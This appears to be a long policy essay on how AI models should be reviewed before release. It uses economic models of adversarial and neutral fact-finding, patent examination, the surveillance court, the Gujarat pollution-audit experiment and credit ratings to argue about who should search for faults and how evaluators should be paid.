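### What silence can prove

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who listens to two opposing parties. It finds the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. This is because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof so as to learn as much as possible from what each party says or leaves out.

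An invented example shows how this can happen. A model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The developer has conclusive evidence of which it is 90% of the time, and an outside critic has it 30% of the time. Each reveals the evidence only if it helps their side. If the model is safe, both stay silent 10% of the time, when the developer has no proof. If the model is unsafe, both stay silent 70% of the time, when the critic has no proof. When a regulator hears nothing from either, there is therefore an 87.5% chance that the model is unsafe. A regulator who treats silence as a failure to prove safety makes the wrong decision in only 5% of all cases.

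Now suppose a neutral investigator has conclusive evidence 60% of the time, the average of the two. In the other 40% of cases, the investigator has learned nothing and can only guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the regulator is wrong 20% of the time. The regulator can't infer anything from the investigator's silence, which is equally likely whether the model is safe or not, but can learn from a developer's silence because a well-informed developer with good news would have shared it.

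The benefit depends on one party being better informed than the other. If the developer and the critic each had evidence 60% of the time, silence from both would leave the odds at 50–50, and the regulator would again be wrong in 20% of cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the arbitrator's own information. AI developers know far more about their models than any outsider, so by this argument the burden of proof should fall on them.

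### Why one investigator may not search both sides

A neutral reviewer must also be willing to look for evidence that may cancel out an earlier discovery. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers this problem, and *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument. Decisions are easier to verify than the information behind them, so whoever hires an investigator may have to base the pay on the decision. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides then looks the same as one who found nothing.

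Suppose a developer offers a model only to selected customers. An authority keeps this arrangement by default, but it can instead allow a general release or withdraw the model. Evidence for release and evidence against it require separate searches, each of which costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. The authority departs from the default only if evidence is found on only one side.

A single investigator receives a fee *w* if the authority leaves the default in either direction, and nothing otherwise. If the investigator searches one side, the chance of earning the fee is *x*. If the investigator searches both, exactly one search has to succeed, which happens with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The extra search is worth doing only if

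2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K* ≥ *xw* − *K*,

which means that *w* must be at least *K*/[*x*(1 − 2*x*)].

At *x* = 0.3, this fee is about 8.3*K*. The investigator earns it 42% of the time, so the expected payment is 3.5*K* for work that costs 2*K*. At *x* = 0.5, the chance of earning the fee is 50% with either one search or two, so the second search costs *K* and adds nothing to the expected payment. Above 0.5, searching both sides makes the fee less likely. So when *x* is 0.5 or higher, no fee based on the decision can make it worthwhile for the investigator to do both searches, even if it pays more for one outcome than the other or also pays for the default.

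The authority could instead hire two advocates, one for release and one against, and pay each only if the decision goes that advocate's way. An advocate wins if their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens with probability *x*(1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.3, each needs a fee of about 4.8*K* and earns it 21% of the time, so the expected total is 2*K*, the cost of the work.

| Chance that a search succeeds (*x*) | Fee for a single investigator | Expected payment | Fee for each of two advocates | Expected total payment |
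|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5*K* | 2.25*K* | 11.1*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.3 | 8.3*K* | 3.5*K* | 4.8*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.4 | 12.5*K* | 6*K* | 4.2*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.5 | No fee works | – | 4*K* | 2*K* |
| 0.7 | No fee works | – | 4.8*K* | 2*K* |

When evidence is hard to find, the single investigator costs only slightly more than the advocates, because two discoveries rarely cancel each other out. But this assumes that the investigator commits to both searches before seeing any results. On these terms, a real reviewer who found a way around the safeguards in the first week would stop, whatever the value of *x*, because good news in the second week could only put the fee at risk.

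The authority might let the investigator hide one of two conflicting discoveries. At *x* = 0.3, an investigator who commits to both searches would then need a fee of only 4.8*K*, with an expected payment of about 2.4*K*. However, in 9% of cases the authority would release or withdraw the model without knowing that contrary evidence existed.

### What changes if evidence itself earns a reward

The single investigator's problem disappears if the authority can pay for evidence directly. At *x* = 0.3, a payment of 3.3*K* for each piece of evidence in either direction makes each search just worth its cost. The expected total payment is 2*K*, the same as with two advocates, and the method works at any value of *x*.

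For AI, the answer therefore depends on how easily an authority can describe and check the evidence it wants. A jailbreak is easy to check, but evidence that a model doesn't deceive its users, or that managers ignored a warning, is much harder to define in a contract. A reviewer paid for reproducible failures would probably produce many jailbreaks and neglect the rest of the company.

Advocates may be worth hiring even if their pay can depend on the information they provide. *Partisan Advocates*, an article in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to such contracts and concludes that people who care about the outcome cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side. A researcher who already worries about a model's risks may not need a large fee to look for them.

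Two advocates also cost much more if they can watch each other's progress. Beniers and colleagues divide the search into two periods. If the advocate for release finds evidence in the first period, the opponent can at best restore the default. The opponent will continue only if it is paid something when the default stands, but then an advocate can collect money without doing any work. If evidence exists for each side half the time and a search finds it 60% of the time, the initial chance of success is again 0.3. Under their formulas, each advocate would then receive about 5.8*K* on average for work that costs 1.7*K*.

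They propose that the advocates search one after the other, so that the authority can base the second advocate's fee on what the first has found. If the first finds evidence for release, the authority pays the second for evidence that restores the default. If the first finds nothing, it pays the second for evidence that leads to withdrawal. Neither advocate then receives more than the work costs. But searching in turn slows the decision, or makes the search less thorough if time is short.

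### What laboratory experiments found

In the 1970s, Thibaut and colleagues tested the claim that opponents help decision-makers overcome their prejudices. In one version of their experiment, two people presented the facts; in the other, one person did. Decision-makers' initial bias had less influence on their final decisions when two people presented the facts, according to *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022).

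Block and colleagues compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures more directly in 2000. In their adversarial version, a referee stayed passive while two parties developed and presented the facts. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the investigation and the parties were only witnesses. When only the party who deserved to lose knew about a damaging fact, the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. But when the other party had a clue about that fact, the adversarial procedure did better.

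This result is the most useful for AI because it links an adversary's value to how much access the adversary has. A critic who can only query the public chatbot may not know which internal test went badly, so a neutral examiner who can question the staff would probably learn more. But a critic who has seen the list of internal tests, or a few suspicious logs, knows what to ask for and has a reason to insist on it.

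Experiments gave less support to Shin's argument about silence. *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding* (Block and Parker, 2000) studied cases where neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial procedure revealed the decisive fact. Decision-makers didn't draw the inferences that Shin's theory requires, and those in the adversarial procedure tended to split the disputed amount equally. According to Guerra and colleagues, a later paper by Block and Parker on the same experiments found that the inquisitorial decisions were more accurate in such cases. An authority that hears a developer and a critic might likewise compromise, for example by slightly delaying a release, when it should have counted the developer's failure to produce proof against the developer.

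On the other hand, Boudreau and McCubbins found in 2008 that competition between two expert witnesses made both more truthful and improved jurors' decisions. In Guerra and colleagues' own experiment, on the cost of disputes, participants spent less on litigation under the inquisitorial procedure, and defendants who had taken care won more often. But the experiment modelled the judge's investigation as a head start for whoever had the stronger case, so it assumed that the judge's evidence would favour the right side. The results are good evidence about spending but little evidence about whether a neutral investigator would find a hidden fault.

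### Patent examiners and the rivals who come after them

Patent offices provide a much larger test, because a neutral examiner reviews every application and motivated opponents later challenge a few of the patents. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that the US patent office has about 8,000 examiners and receives about 600,000 applications a year. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours on each application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. A company sued over a patent may spend far longer trying to prove that the invention wasn't new.

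Frakes and Wasserman point out that the law presumes a patent application meets the requirements, so the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. An examiner who runs out of time therefore tends to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) tested this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* by following individual examiners through promotions, each of which cuts their time per application by about 10% to 15%. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them.

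IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) gives some of the figures from a study of 1.4 million applications. Examiners at the senior pay grade GS-14 had a grant rate 29% higher than those at the junior grade GS-7. The two researchers estimated that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. They followed the same examiners over time, which reduces the risk that the gap arose because senior examiners were more lenient to begin with. However, the conclusion that the additional patents were invalid depends on the assumption that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

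Lawyers disagree about whether the patent office should search harder. Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that it shouldn't, because owners never license or litigate most patents. He thought society should concentrate its effort on the few that matter, when a court can examine them closely. Wasserman and Frakes (2019) argued the opposite in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*. Using newer estimates, they calculated that giving examiners more time would save more on later lawsuits and applications than it would cost.

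Lemley's argument is a good reason for light reviews of ordinary AI products, but a poor one for light reviews of the most capable models. Doubling the time examiners spend on every patent application would add about 11 million hours a year. But developers release only a few leading models a year, and people will use nearly all of them heavily. Waiting for an adversary to find problems is also more dangerous with AI. A court can cancel a bad patent, and the losses until then are mostly financial. If an attacker is the first to discover that a model gives useful help with a weapon, nobody can reverse the harm or recall copies of a model whose weights are public.

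### A court that hears one side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has neutral judges, but they usually hear only from the government. The court considers secret requests to monitor people whom investigators suspect of working for foreign powers. Those people can't object, because warning them would defeat the purpose of the monitoring.

In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four applications. The FBI hadn't told the court, for example, that another government agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" for several years, which might have explained some of his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer later pleaded guilty to altering an email about this relationship.

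The Page case may have been unusually bad. In 2020, the Inspector General compared 25 other applications with the FBI's files and found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of them, but the Justice Department later told the court that very few were material. Even so, the judges had no practical way to discover errors, material or not. They were neutral, but they relied on an account by a party that wanted a particular decision. A reviewer of an AI system is in a similar position if they receive only the developer's safety case and have no right to open the underlying records.

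The Inspector General wasn't an adversary either. The office had no client to defend, and it found the errors by reading the FBI's files and interviewing many witnesses. This is strong evidence that neutral reviewers can uncover what another party left out, if they have the access and the time. But the investigation started after the surveillance had ended, during a political fight in which many people wanted to know what had gone wrong. It is less clear that the office would have examined an obscure application as thoroughly.

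Since 2015, the law has provided for outside advisers with security clearances to give the court an independent view. The court is supposed to appoint one mainly for new or significant legal questions, so a routine application with a misleading account of the facts may never reach an adviser. Even if it did, an adviser who saw only the application couldn't know what the FBI had left out. The advisers make the court's legal reasoning less one-sided, but they don't replace a search of the files.

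### The case for neutrality

Advocates also have faults. A critic who finds proof that a safeguard works has no reason to report it, while a neutral reviewer might. If the developer hasn't found the proof either, the authority would keep a restriction it should have lifted. A critic who wants to stop a release could also exaggerate, for example by describing a textbook chemistry answer as a recipe for a weapon, and an authority without chemists might believe it.

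*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares opposing parties, who have better information, with an investigator, who is neutral. In its model, the adversarial decision depends on each side's most favourable piece of evidence, while the investigator averages all the evidence. Neither procedure is always better, and for an AI system the choice depends partly on the question. Averaging is a sensible way to estimate how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but it could hide the one attack that defeats every filter.

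Unequal resources are a more serious problem. Suppose each attempt to find favourable evidence has a 30% chance of success, and the developer has the resources for ten independent attempts while its critic has the resources for one. The developer will find favourable evidence 97% of the time and the critic 30% of the time. Only the developer will have evidence in 68% of cases, and only the critic in less than 1%. An authority that treated this as a fair contest would nearly always side with the developer or keep the default.

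Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, reached a similar conclusion about criminal trials. In their model, the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost than the inquisitorial one. But the inquisitorial procedure may still be better because the state controls the whole budget, whereas what each side can spend in an adversarial trial depends largely on its wealth. Public money for the critic would reduce this problem in AI but probably not remove it, because the leading developers can spend far more on testing than any evaluator.

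Opponents also duplicate work and spend money trying to outdo each other. *Rent-Seeking through Litigation* (Parisi, 2000) treats the adversarial and inquisitorial systems as two ends of a scale, with mixtures between them. In Guerra and colleagues' extension of this model, parties disputing damages of 100 spend an average of 100 between them if the judge's own investigation has no influence. That total falls by one for each point of advantage the investigation gives the stronger case. Two teams testing the same AI model would similarly duplicate some tests, and they would need two sets of accounts, secure rooms and support staff.

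The public may have no advocate. A patent holder's rivals would profit from getting the patent cancelled, but the danger from an AI model may be spread over millions of people, each with an expected loss too small to justify paying for a search. A competing developer has the money and skill to search and would like to embarrass a rival, but it may not want to set a standard that its own next model couldn't meet. Someone with public money therefore has to do the search or create an adversary to do it.

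### An examiner with its own red team

The theory and the evidence favour separating the search for faults from the decision on whether a model should go on sale. An examiner can stay neutral on that decision while employing a red team whose only task is to find faults. The examiner would judge the red team by the faults it found and could confirm, rather than by how many releases it stopped. Paying for evidence in this way allowed a single investigator to match two advocates.

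An examiner's red team could also have better access than an outside group of hackers. In the 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent, government testers who knew how the system worked combined several weaknesses into one attack. The laboratory results on partial clues suggest that an adversary's value comes from this kind of help. The red team's access should therefore include the developer's list of failed tests and known problems, so the team doesn't waste weeks rediscovering them.

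The red team and the examiner work for the same director, who could shorten the search or weaken its findings to avoid a dispute with a developer. To guard against this, the red team could attach its own findings to the examiner's report, edited only to remove dangerous details, and the examiner would have to answer each one in writing. Another precaution would be to plant faults in some test models, as researchers did in the auditing games, and measure how many the red team finds.

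### An appointed critic of the safety case

A safety case gives a critic a clear target, because the developer has to set out the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. The examiner could appoint someone to attack the argument before deciding whether to accept it. Beniers and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which one side searches first and the other responds to what it finds.

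For the earlier chemical claim, which involved a skilled tester and forty hours, the developer would submit its evidence and a complete list of the relevant tests, including the ones it didn't rely on. The critic might notice that all the testers wrote in English, or that the developer left out a test in which the filters were slower to respond. The critic could request the missing transcripts and run a few new attacks. The developer would reply, perhaps with more evidence or a narrower claim, and the examiner would decide which objections the developer had answered.

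A critic can also challenge reasoning that no red team could test. If the safety case depends on staff noticing a suspicious account within an hour, the critic can ask for records of past incidents. If it depends on two safeguards failing independently, the critic can look for a single error that disables both.

A critic paid only when the examiner rejected the safety case would have a reason to exaggerate, and might ignore a flaw that called for a small repair. Paying critics for each important flaw the examiner confirmed would be safer. This would work best for factual errors and successful attacks. But the examiner would have to judge how serious each weakness in an argument was, and developers and critics would both try to influence that judgement.

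The examiner also needs to know how much a clean report lowers the chance of a fatal flaw. Suppose one safety case in five has such a flaw. If the critic finds these flaws 60% of the time, a clean report reduces the chance that one exists from 20% to about 9%. If the critic finds them only 10% of the time, the chance falls to about 18%. Examiners could estimate a critic's success rate by including safety cases with deliberate errors among those the critic reviews.

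Some appointed critics may not search hard, especially if they think the model is safe. Choosing people who already doubt the developer's claim would help, since the theory suggests that they need less incentive to search. They would have to follow the same confidentiality rules as other reviewers, and the examiner would have to check their claims as carefully as the developer's. A developer will reasonably object to a critic who opposes all advanced AI. It could challenge an appointment over a conflict of interest or a record of leaking secrets, but letting it reject people merely for being critical would defeat the purpose of the role.

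### Bounties

A bounty pays for evidence directly and lets anyone search. The formula from the worked example gives its minimum size, *K*/*x*. If a serious attempt costs $20,000 and has a 1% chance of success, the reward has to be about $2 million before a searcher who cares only about money will try. It has to be even larger if only the first person to report a flaw gets paid.

The necessary reward rises as systems improve. If better safeguards reduce the chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, it rises to $20 million. A developer that leaves the reward unchanged may stop receiving reports because people have stopped looking, and it would be easy to mistake the lack of reports for proof that the system is secure. Anyone who cites a bounty programme as evidence of safety should therefore state the reward and how many skilled people made a serious attempt. Many people search out of curiosity, concern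 for the public or a desire for recognition, which lowers the necessary reward but makes it harder to predict.

An authority could fund a bounty and judge the claims itself, so that the developer didn't control what counted as a flaw. But bounties favour faults that an outsider can demonstrate quickly. They can't uncover a developer's decision to ignore a warning unless an employee is willing to report it.

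### A public advocate with access

An authority could also appoint a public advocate to represent the people a model might harm. Unlike a critic of a safety case, the advocate could raise questions that the developer left out. If a developer submitted a careful argument about chemical weapons, for example, the advocate could ask why the developer had not addressed fraud.

The surveillance court's advisers show what such an office would need. It should take part in every important case, not only when the decision-maker thinks a question is new. It should be able to inspect the records behind the developer's account, since an advocate who reads only the finished safety case will miss whatever the developer omitted. It would need its own technical staff, or the money to hire an evaluator. Its budget shouldn't depend on the developer or on how many releases it blocks.

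People have different interests in a release. A patient may benefit from a model that speeds up medical research, while someone else bears more of the risk from its misuse. The developer will probably argue for the benefits, so the advocate could concentrate on the risks. But some people who would benefit have needs that differ from the developer's, such as speakers of a language it finds unprofitable to support. The examiner would still have to consider them, which is one reason to give the final decision to someone who doesn't advocate for either side.

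## How do payment and appointment affect what a reviewer reports?

In most industries, the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. If AI companies do the same, a reviewer with the access and skill to find a serious fault in a system may still understate it to keep the client.

### What the developer and the reviewer want

A developer wants to release its model on time, be known for care and keep its methods secret. The public shares some of these interests, since it gains nothing when a trivial fault delays a useful product and is safer if nobody steals the weights. But a delay costs the developer revenue, while the harm it prevents may fall mostly on other people, so the developer will accept more risk than the public would. Their interests in secrecy also differ, because a confidentiality clause that protects the weights can hide an embarrassing finding.

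The developer has good reason to learn about faults before its customers or an attacker do, so it may welcome a harsh report in private but resist making it public.

A reviewer wants income, continued access and a good reputation. Readers value a reviewer who finds faults, but a developer may prefer one who is discreet and easy to work with. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that a reviewer's staff may own shares they can't sell yet in an AI company they used to work for, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have reviewed. A reviewer can also gain from raising alarm, since a frightening discovery attracts publicity and perhaps donations.

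A reviewer can usually soften a report without lying. They can accept the developer's explanation without checking it, test a narrower claim, or describe a serious flaw as an area for improvement.

### When softening pays

Suppose an honest report has a probability *q* of costing the reviewer future fees worth *F*. A softened report keeps the client, but there is a probability *d* that someone exposes it and the reviewer suffers a penalty *P*. A reviewer who cares only about money will soften the report if

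*qF* > *dP*.

For example, an evaluator might expect $10 million of future work from a developer and see a 50% risk of losing it by reporting a flaw. Reporting the flaw would therefore cost it $5 million on average. If the penalty for a false report is $20 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $2 million, so the evaluator is $3 million better off softening the report. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected penalty is $6 million, and reporting honestly is better by $1 million. The two choices have the same expected cost when the chance of detection is 25%.

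A reviewer who misleads readers could face a fine, a lawsuit, or the loss of a licence or other clients. Many reviewers would refuse to mislead readers however much they were paid. But some bias is unconscious, and a penalty won't deter people who believe they are being fair. Psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. If unconscious bias were the whole explanation for misleading reports, changing how auditors are paid would make little difference.

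### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Researchers tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits from 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half to have audits under new rules:

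- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
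- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants kept the old system and paid about $480 for an audit on average. A proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around $800, so auditors had evidently often skipped some of the measurements.

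Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked some of these plants and found that the ordinary audits were misleading. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the re-checks. Another 59% of the re-checks were over the limit. If the plants had been aiming to stay just within the law, the re-checks would have clustered just below the limit too.

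The table covers all the air and water pollutants, using percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Readings over the limit, according to auditors | Readings over the limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 15.5% | 44.3% |
| The researchers, from a central fund | 33.1% | 38.5% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported only about a third as many violations as the re-checks found, while auditors under the new rules reported about 86% as many. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

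Some audit firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules than at the others. This is strong evidence that the auditors' incentives caused the difference, because it rules out the explanation that more honest firms had joined the new scheme. It also suggests that incentives can affect auditors' bias.

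The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator treated extreme violations much more severely. It threatened to close the plant or had its utilities cut off in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading exceeded the limit by under 50%. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimated average reduction also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

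Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They argue that the changes reinforce each other, because an auditor whose work wasn't re-checked could keep the higher fee and do no more work, or take a bribe from the plant, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers without random assignment. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

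In a typical year, about 30% of plants under either system submitted no audit. Under the old system, the most polluting plants seem to have been especially likely not to submit one. Better incentives for auditors do not stop companies from avoiding audits.

### What carries over to AI

The most important difference is that AI safety has no simple quantity to re-measure. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney in the same fortnight should get similar readings, but competent red teams may get very different results from the same model because one thought of a better attack. If the second team finds a jailbreak the first missed, this doesn't show the first was dishonest.

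An accuracy bonus could even do harm. An evaluator paid for agreeing with a second team would have a reason to run standard tests that both teams were likely to choose, and might leave out an unusual discovery that the other team was unlikely to make. In Gujarat, agreement with the re-check was a good measure of honesty, but an AI reviewer is often most useful when it finds something nobody else has found.

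An authority could still re-check parts of an AI audit by saving the exact version of the model and having a second team repeat a sample of the reported tests. This would catch invented results and some careless ones, but not tests that the reviewer chose because the model was sure to pass. To catch those, the second team would need the reviewer's notes, abandoned tests and early drafts.

Assigning reviewers at random and ranking them by accuracy would also be harder in AI, because only a few companies develop the most capable models and few evaluators have the skills for any given test. The researchers could do both in Gujarat because it had hundreds of similar plants and about 40 audit firms. A Gujarat auditor also needed little from the plant beyond entry and a sample, whereas an AI reviewer depends on the developer for accounts, computing power and explanations. The developer can be unhelpful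 with any of these even if someone else appointed the reviewer.

The plants also cleaned up because they expected penalties. More truthful reports about AI models may change developers' behaviour less if no authority can act on those reports. The finding most likely to apply to AI auditing is that the same professionals wrote different reports when someone other than the client chose and paid them, and they knew someone might check their work.

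### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. This is closer to AI auditing than pollution auditing is, because a rating is a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies that issued the debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. Companies weren't randomly assigned to these conditions, but the pattern matches what the softening calculation predicts as *F* grows.

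Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single credit rating agency. One rated complex bundles of debt for clients, and the other monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team, which was less involved in the sale, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An evaluator could similarly separate the staff who negotiate with developers from those who write the conclusions.

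In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would charge for their work upfront. This makes it harder for a client to pay only for a rating it likes. But the client can still take its next job elsewhere, so the agency has a reason to please it.

The best-known failure is in financial auditing, where the firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing its accounts. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Andersen went out of business soon after Enron did, so even the risk of ruin doesn't always keep an auditor honest. The people handling an account may benefit from the fees for years before anyone discovers the problem, and the penalty falls on the whole firm.

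In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of public companies. It decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. Its inspectors also review selected audits to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to support its conclusion. This is a more realistic model for AI than the Gujarat re-checks because the inspectors don't need to repeat the audit. They can criticise an auditor who accepted management's explanation without testing it, even if the explanation was true.

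Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. For an auditor deciding whether to soften a report, it would raise both the chance of being caught and the penalty. But under the PCAOB, companies still hire and pay their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentive this creates.

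### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's law on hiring software has required employers to hire an independent auditor for a yearly bias audit, publish the results and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

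The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because some of them may not have used a tool that it covers. But employers largely decided for themselves whether their tools were covered. Groves and colleagues, in *Auditing Work* (2024), interviewed 16 experts and people working under the law and found that it didn't clearly define the tools or an "independent auditor". Auditors, software companies and employers had to work out what the law meant in practice. An employer that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have concluded that its tool wasn't covered, so the published audits may be unusually favourable.

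The threat of punishment was also weak. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Repeated fines could add up, but only if the city noticed the violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". Among other failings, the responsible department had handled complaints poorly and carried out inaccurate compliance reviews.

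New York's experience shows that a legal duty to commission an audit achieves little if companies can decide whether the duty applies to them and the authority rarely checks. It doesn't show whether the auditors softened their reports, because nobody re-checked their results as the engineers did in Gujarat.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money. It "does not accept compensation" for its risk assessments, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It says its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and that it has a small contract with the EU AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to CNBC (2026).

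METR still needs access. Developers give it large amounts of free computing on their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It also works with the same companies repeatedly, and lists six publications from March to November 2026 on Anthropic's models, monitoring or risk reports. If Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR wouldn't lose any fees, but it would lose much of the material that makes its work valuable to readers and donors. So *F* can be large even when the client pays nothing. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships influenced its Frontier Risk Report.

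However, a well-known evaluator has some protection against losing access. Developers have publicly promised to admit independent reviewers, and a developer that dropped METR after a critical report would have to explain why. A new organisation has less of this protection.

Developers can also reduce what an evaluator learns without ending the relationship. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety employees OpenAI fired in the autumn, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and told CNBC that it had fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. If employees are afraid, whatever the reason, an evaluator may get fewer candid answers even though nobody has refused a request that it could report.

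Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks for a fair market fee because it wants evaluation to become a sustainable industry, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the result, accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and bars staff from working on companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they don't remove the hope of another contract. Still, Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI in December, which shows that an evaluator that normally charges developers can criticise one during an assignment.

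Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators, although Anthropic has said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment isn't enough, because an auditor also has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Donations create a different kind of dependence. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, reports in *Funders* that it received $22.7 million from a single donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. A donor has no product to release, so it has less reason than a developer to want a favorable report. But donors who worry about AI may prefer to fund people who find dangers, and they can change their priorities at short notice. An evaluator with several unrelated donors is more independent than one with a single large donor.

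### Testing the remedies

Most proposed remedies change one of the four quantities in the softening calculation. The table uses invented figures. It starts from the case with a 10% chance of detection and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Expected loss from honesty | Expected penalty for softening | Better-paid choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | $2m | Softening |
| Rotation reduces future fees to $3m | $1.5m | $2m | Honesty |
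| An outside fund chooses the reviewer, reducing the risk of losing work to 10% | $1m | $2m | Honesty |
| Liability raises the penalty to $60m | $5m | $6m | Honesty |
| Liability raises the penalty to $60m, but the reviewer has only $5m to lose | $5m | $0.5m | Softening |

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading developers to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the reviewers. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at 2025 levels would be about $10 million to $50 million for a large developer. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so even a $10 million contribution could probably pay for several.

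A pooled fund makes it harder for one developer to punish a reviewer, but developers as a group may still prefer lenient reviews. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the developers' Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money and that an independent non-profit run the fund. If contributions are voluntary, companies can stop paying after a year of unfavourable reviews. A compulsory levy would prevent this. Neither arrangement guarantees access, so a developer could still be slow to help a reviewer it didn't choose.

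The Gujarat experiment supports having a regulator assign the reviewer more directly than it supports the other remedies, at least in combination with re-checks. Choosing at random from all reviewers would make little sense for AI, because it might send a hacking specialist to assess biological risks. The regulator could draw from a shortlist of qualified evaluators, but for some subjects only one might qualify. Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where a reviewer needs time to learn how a company works, as an AI reviewer would. A developer could reasonably object to a reviewer with poor security, but an unlimited right to object would let it reject reviewers until it got the one it wanted.

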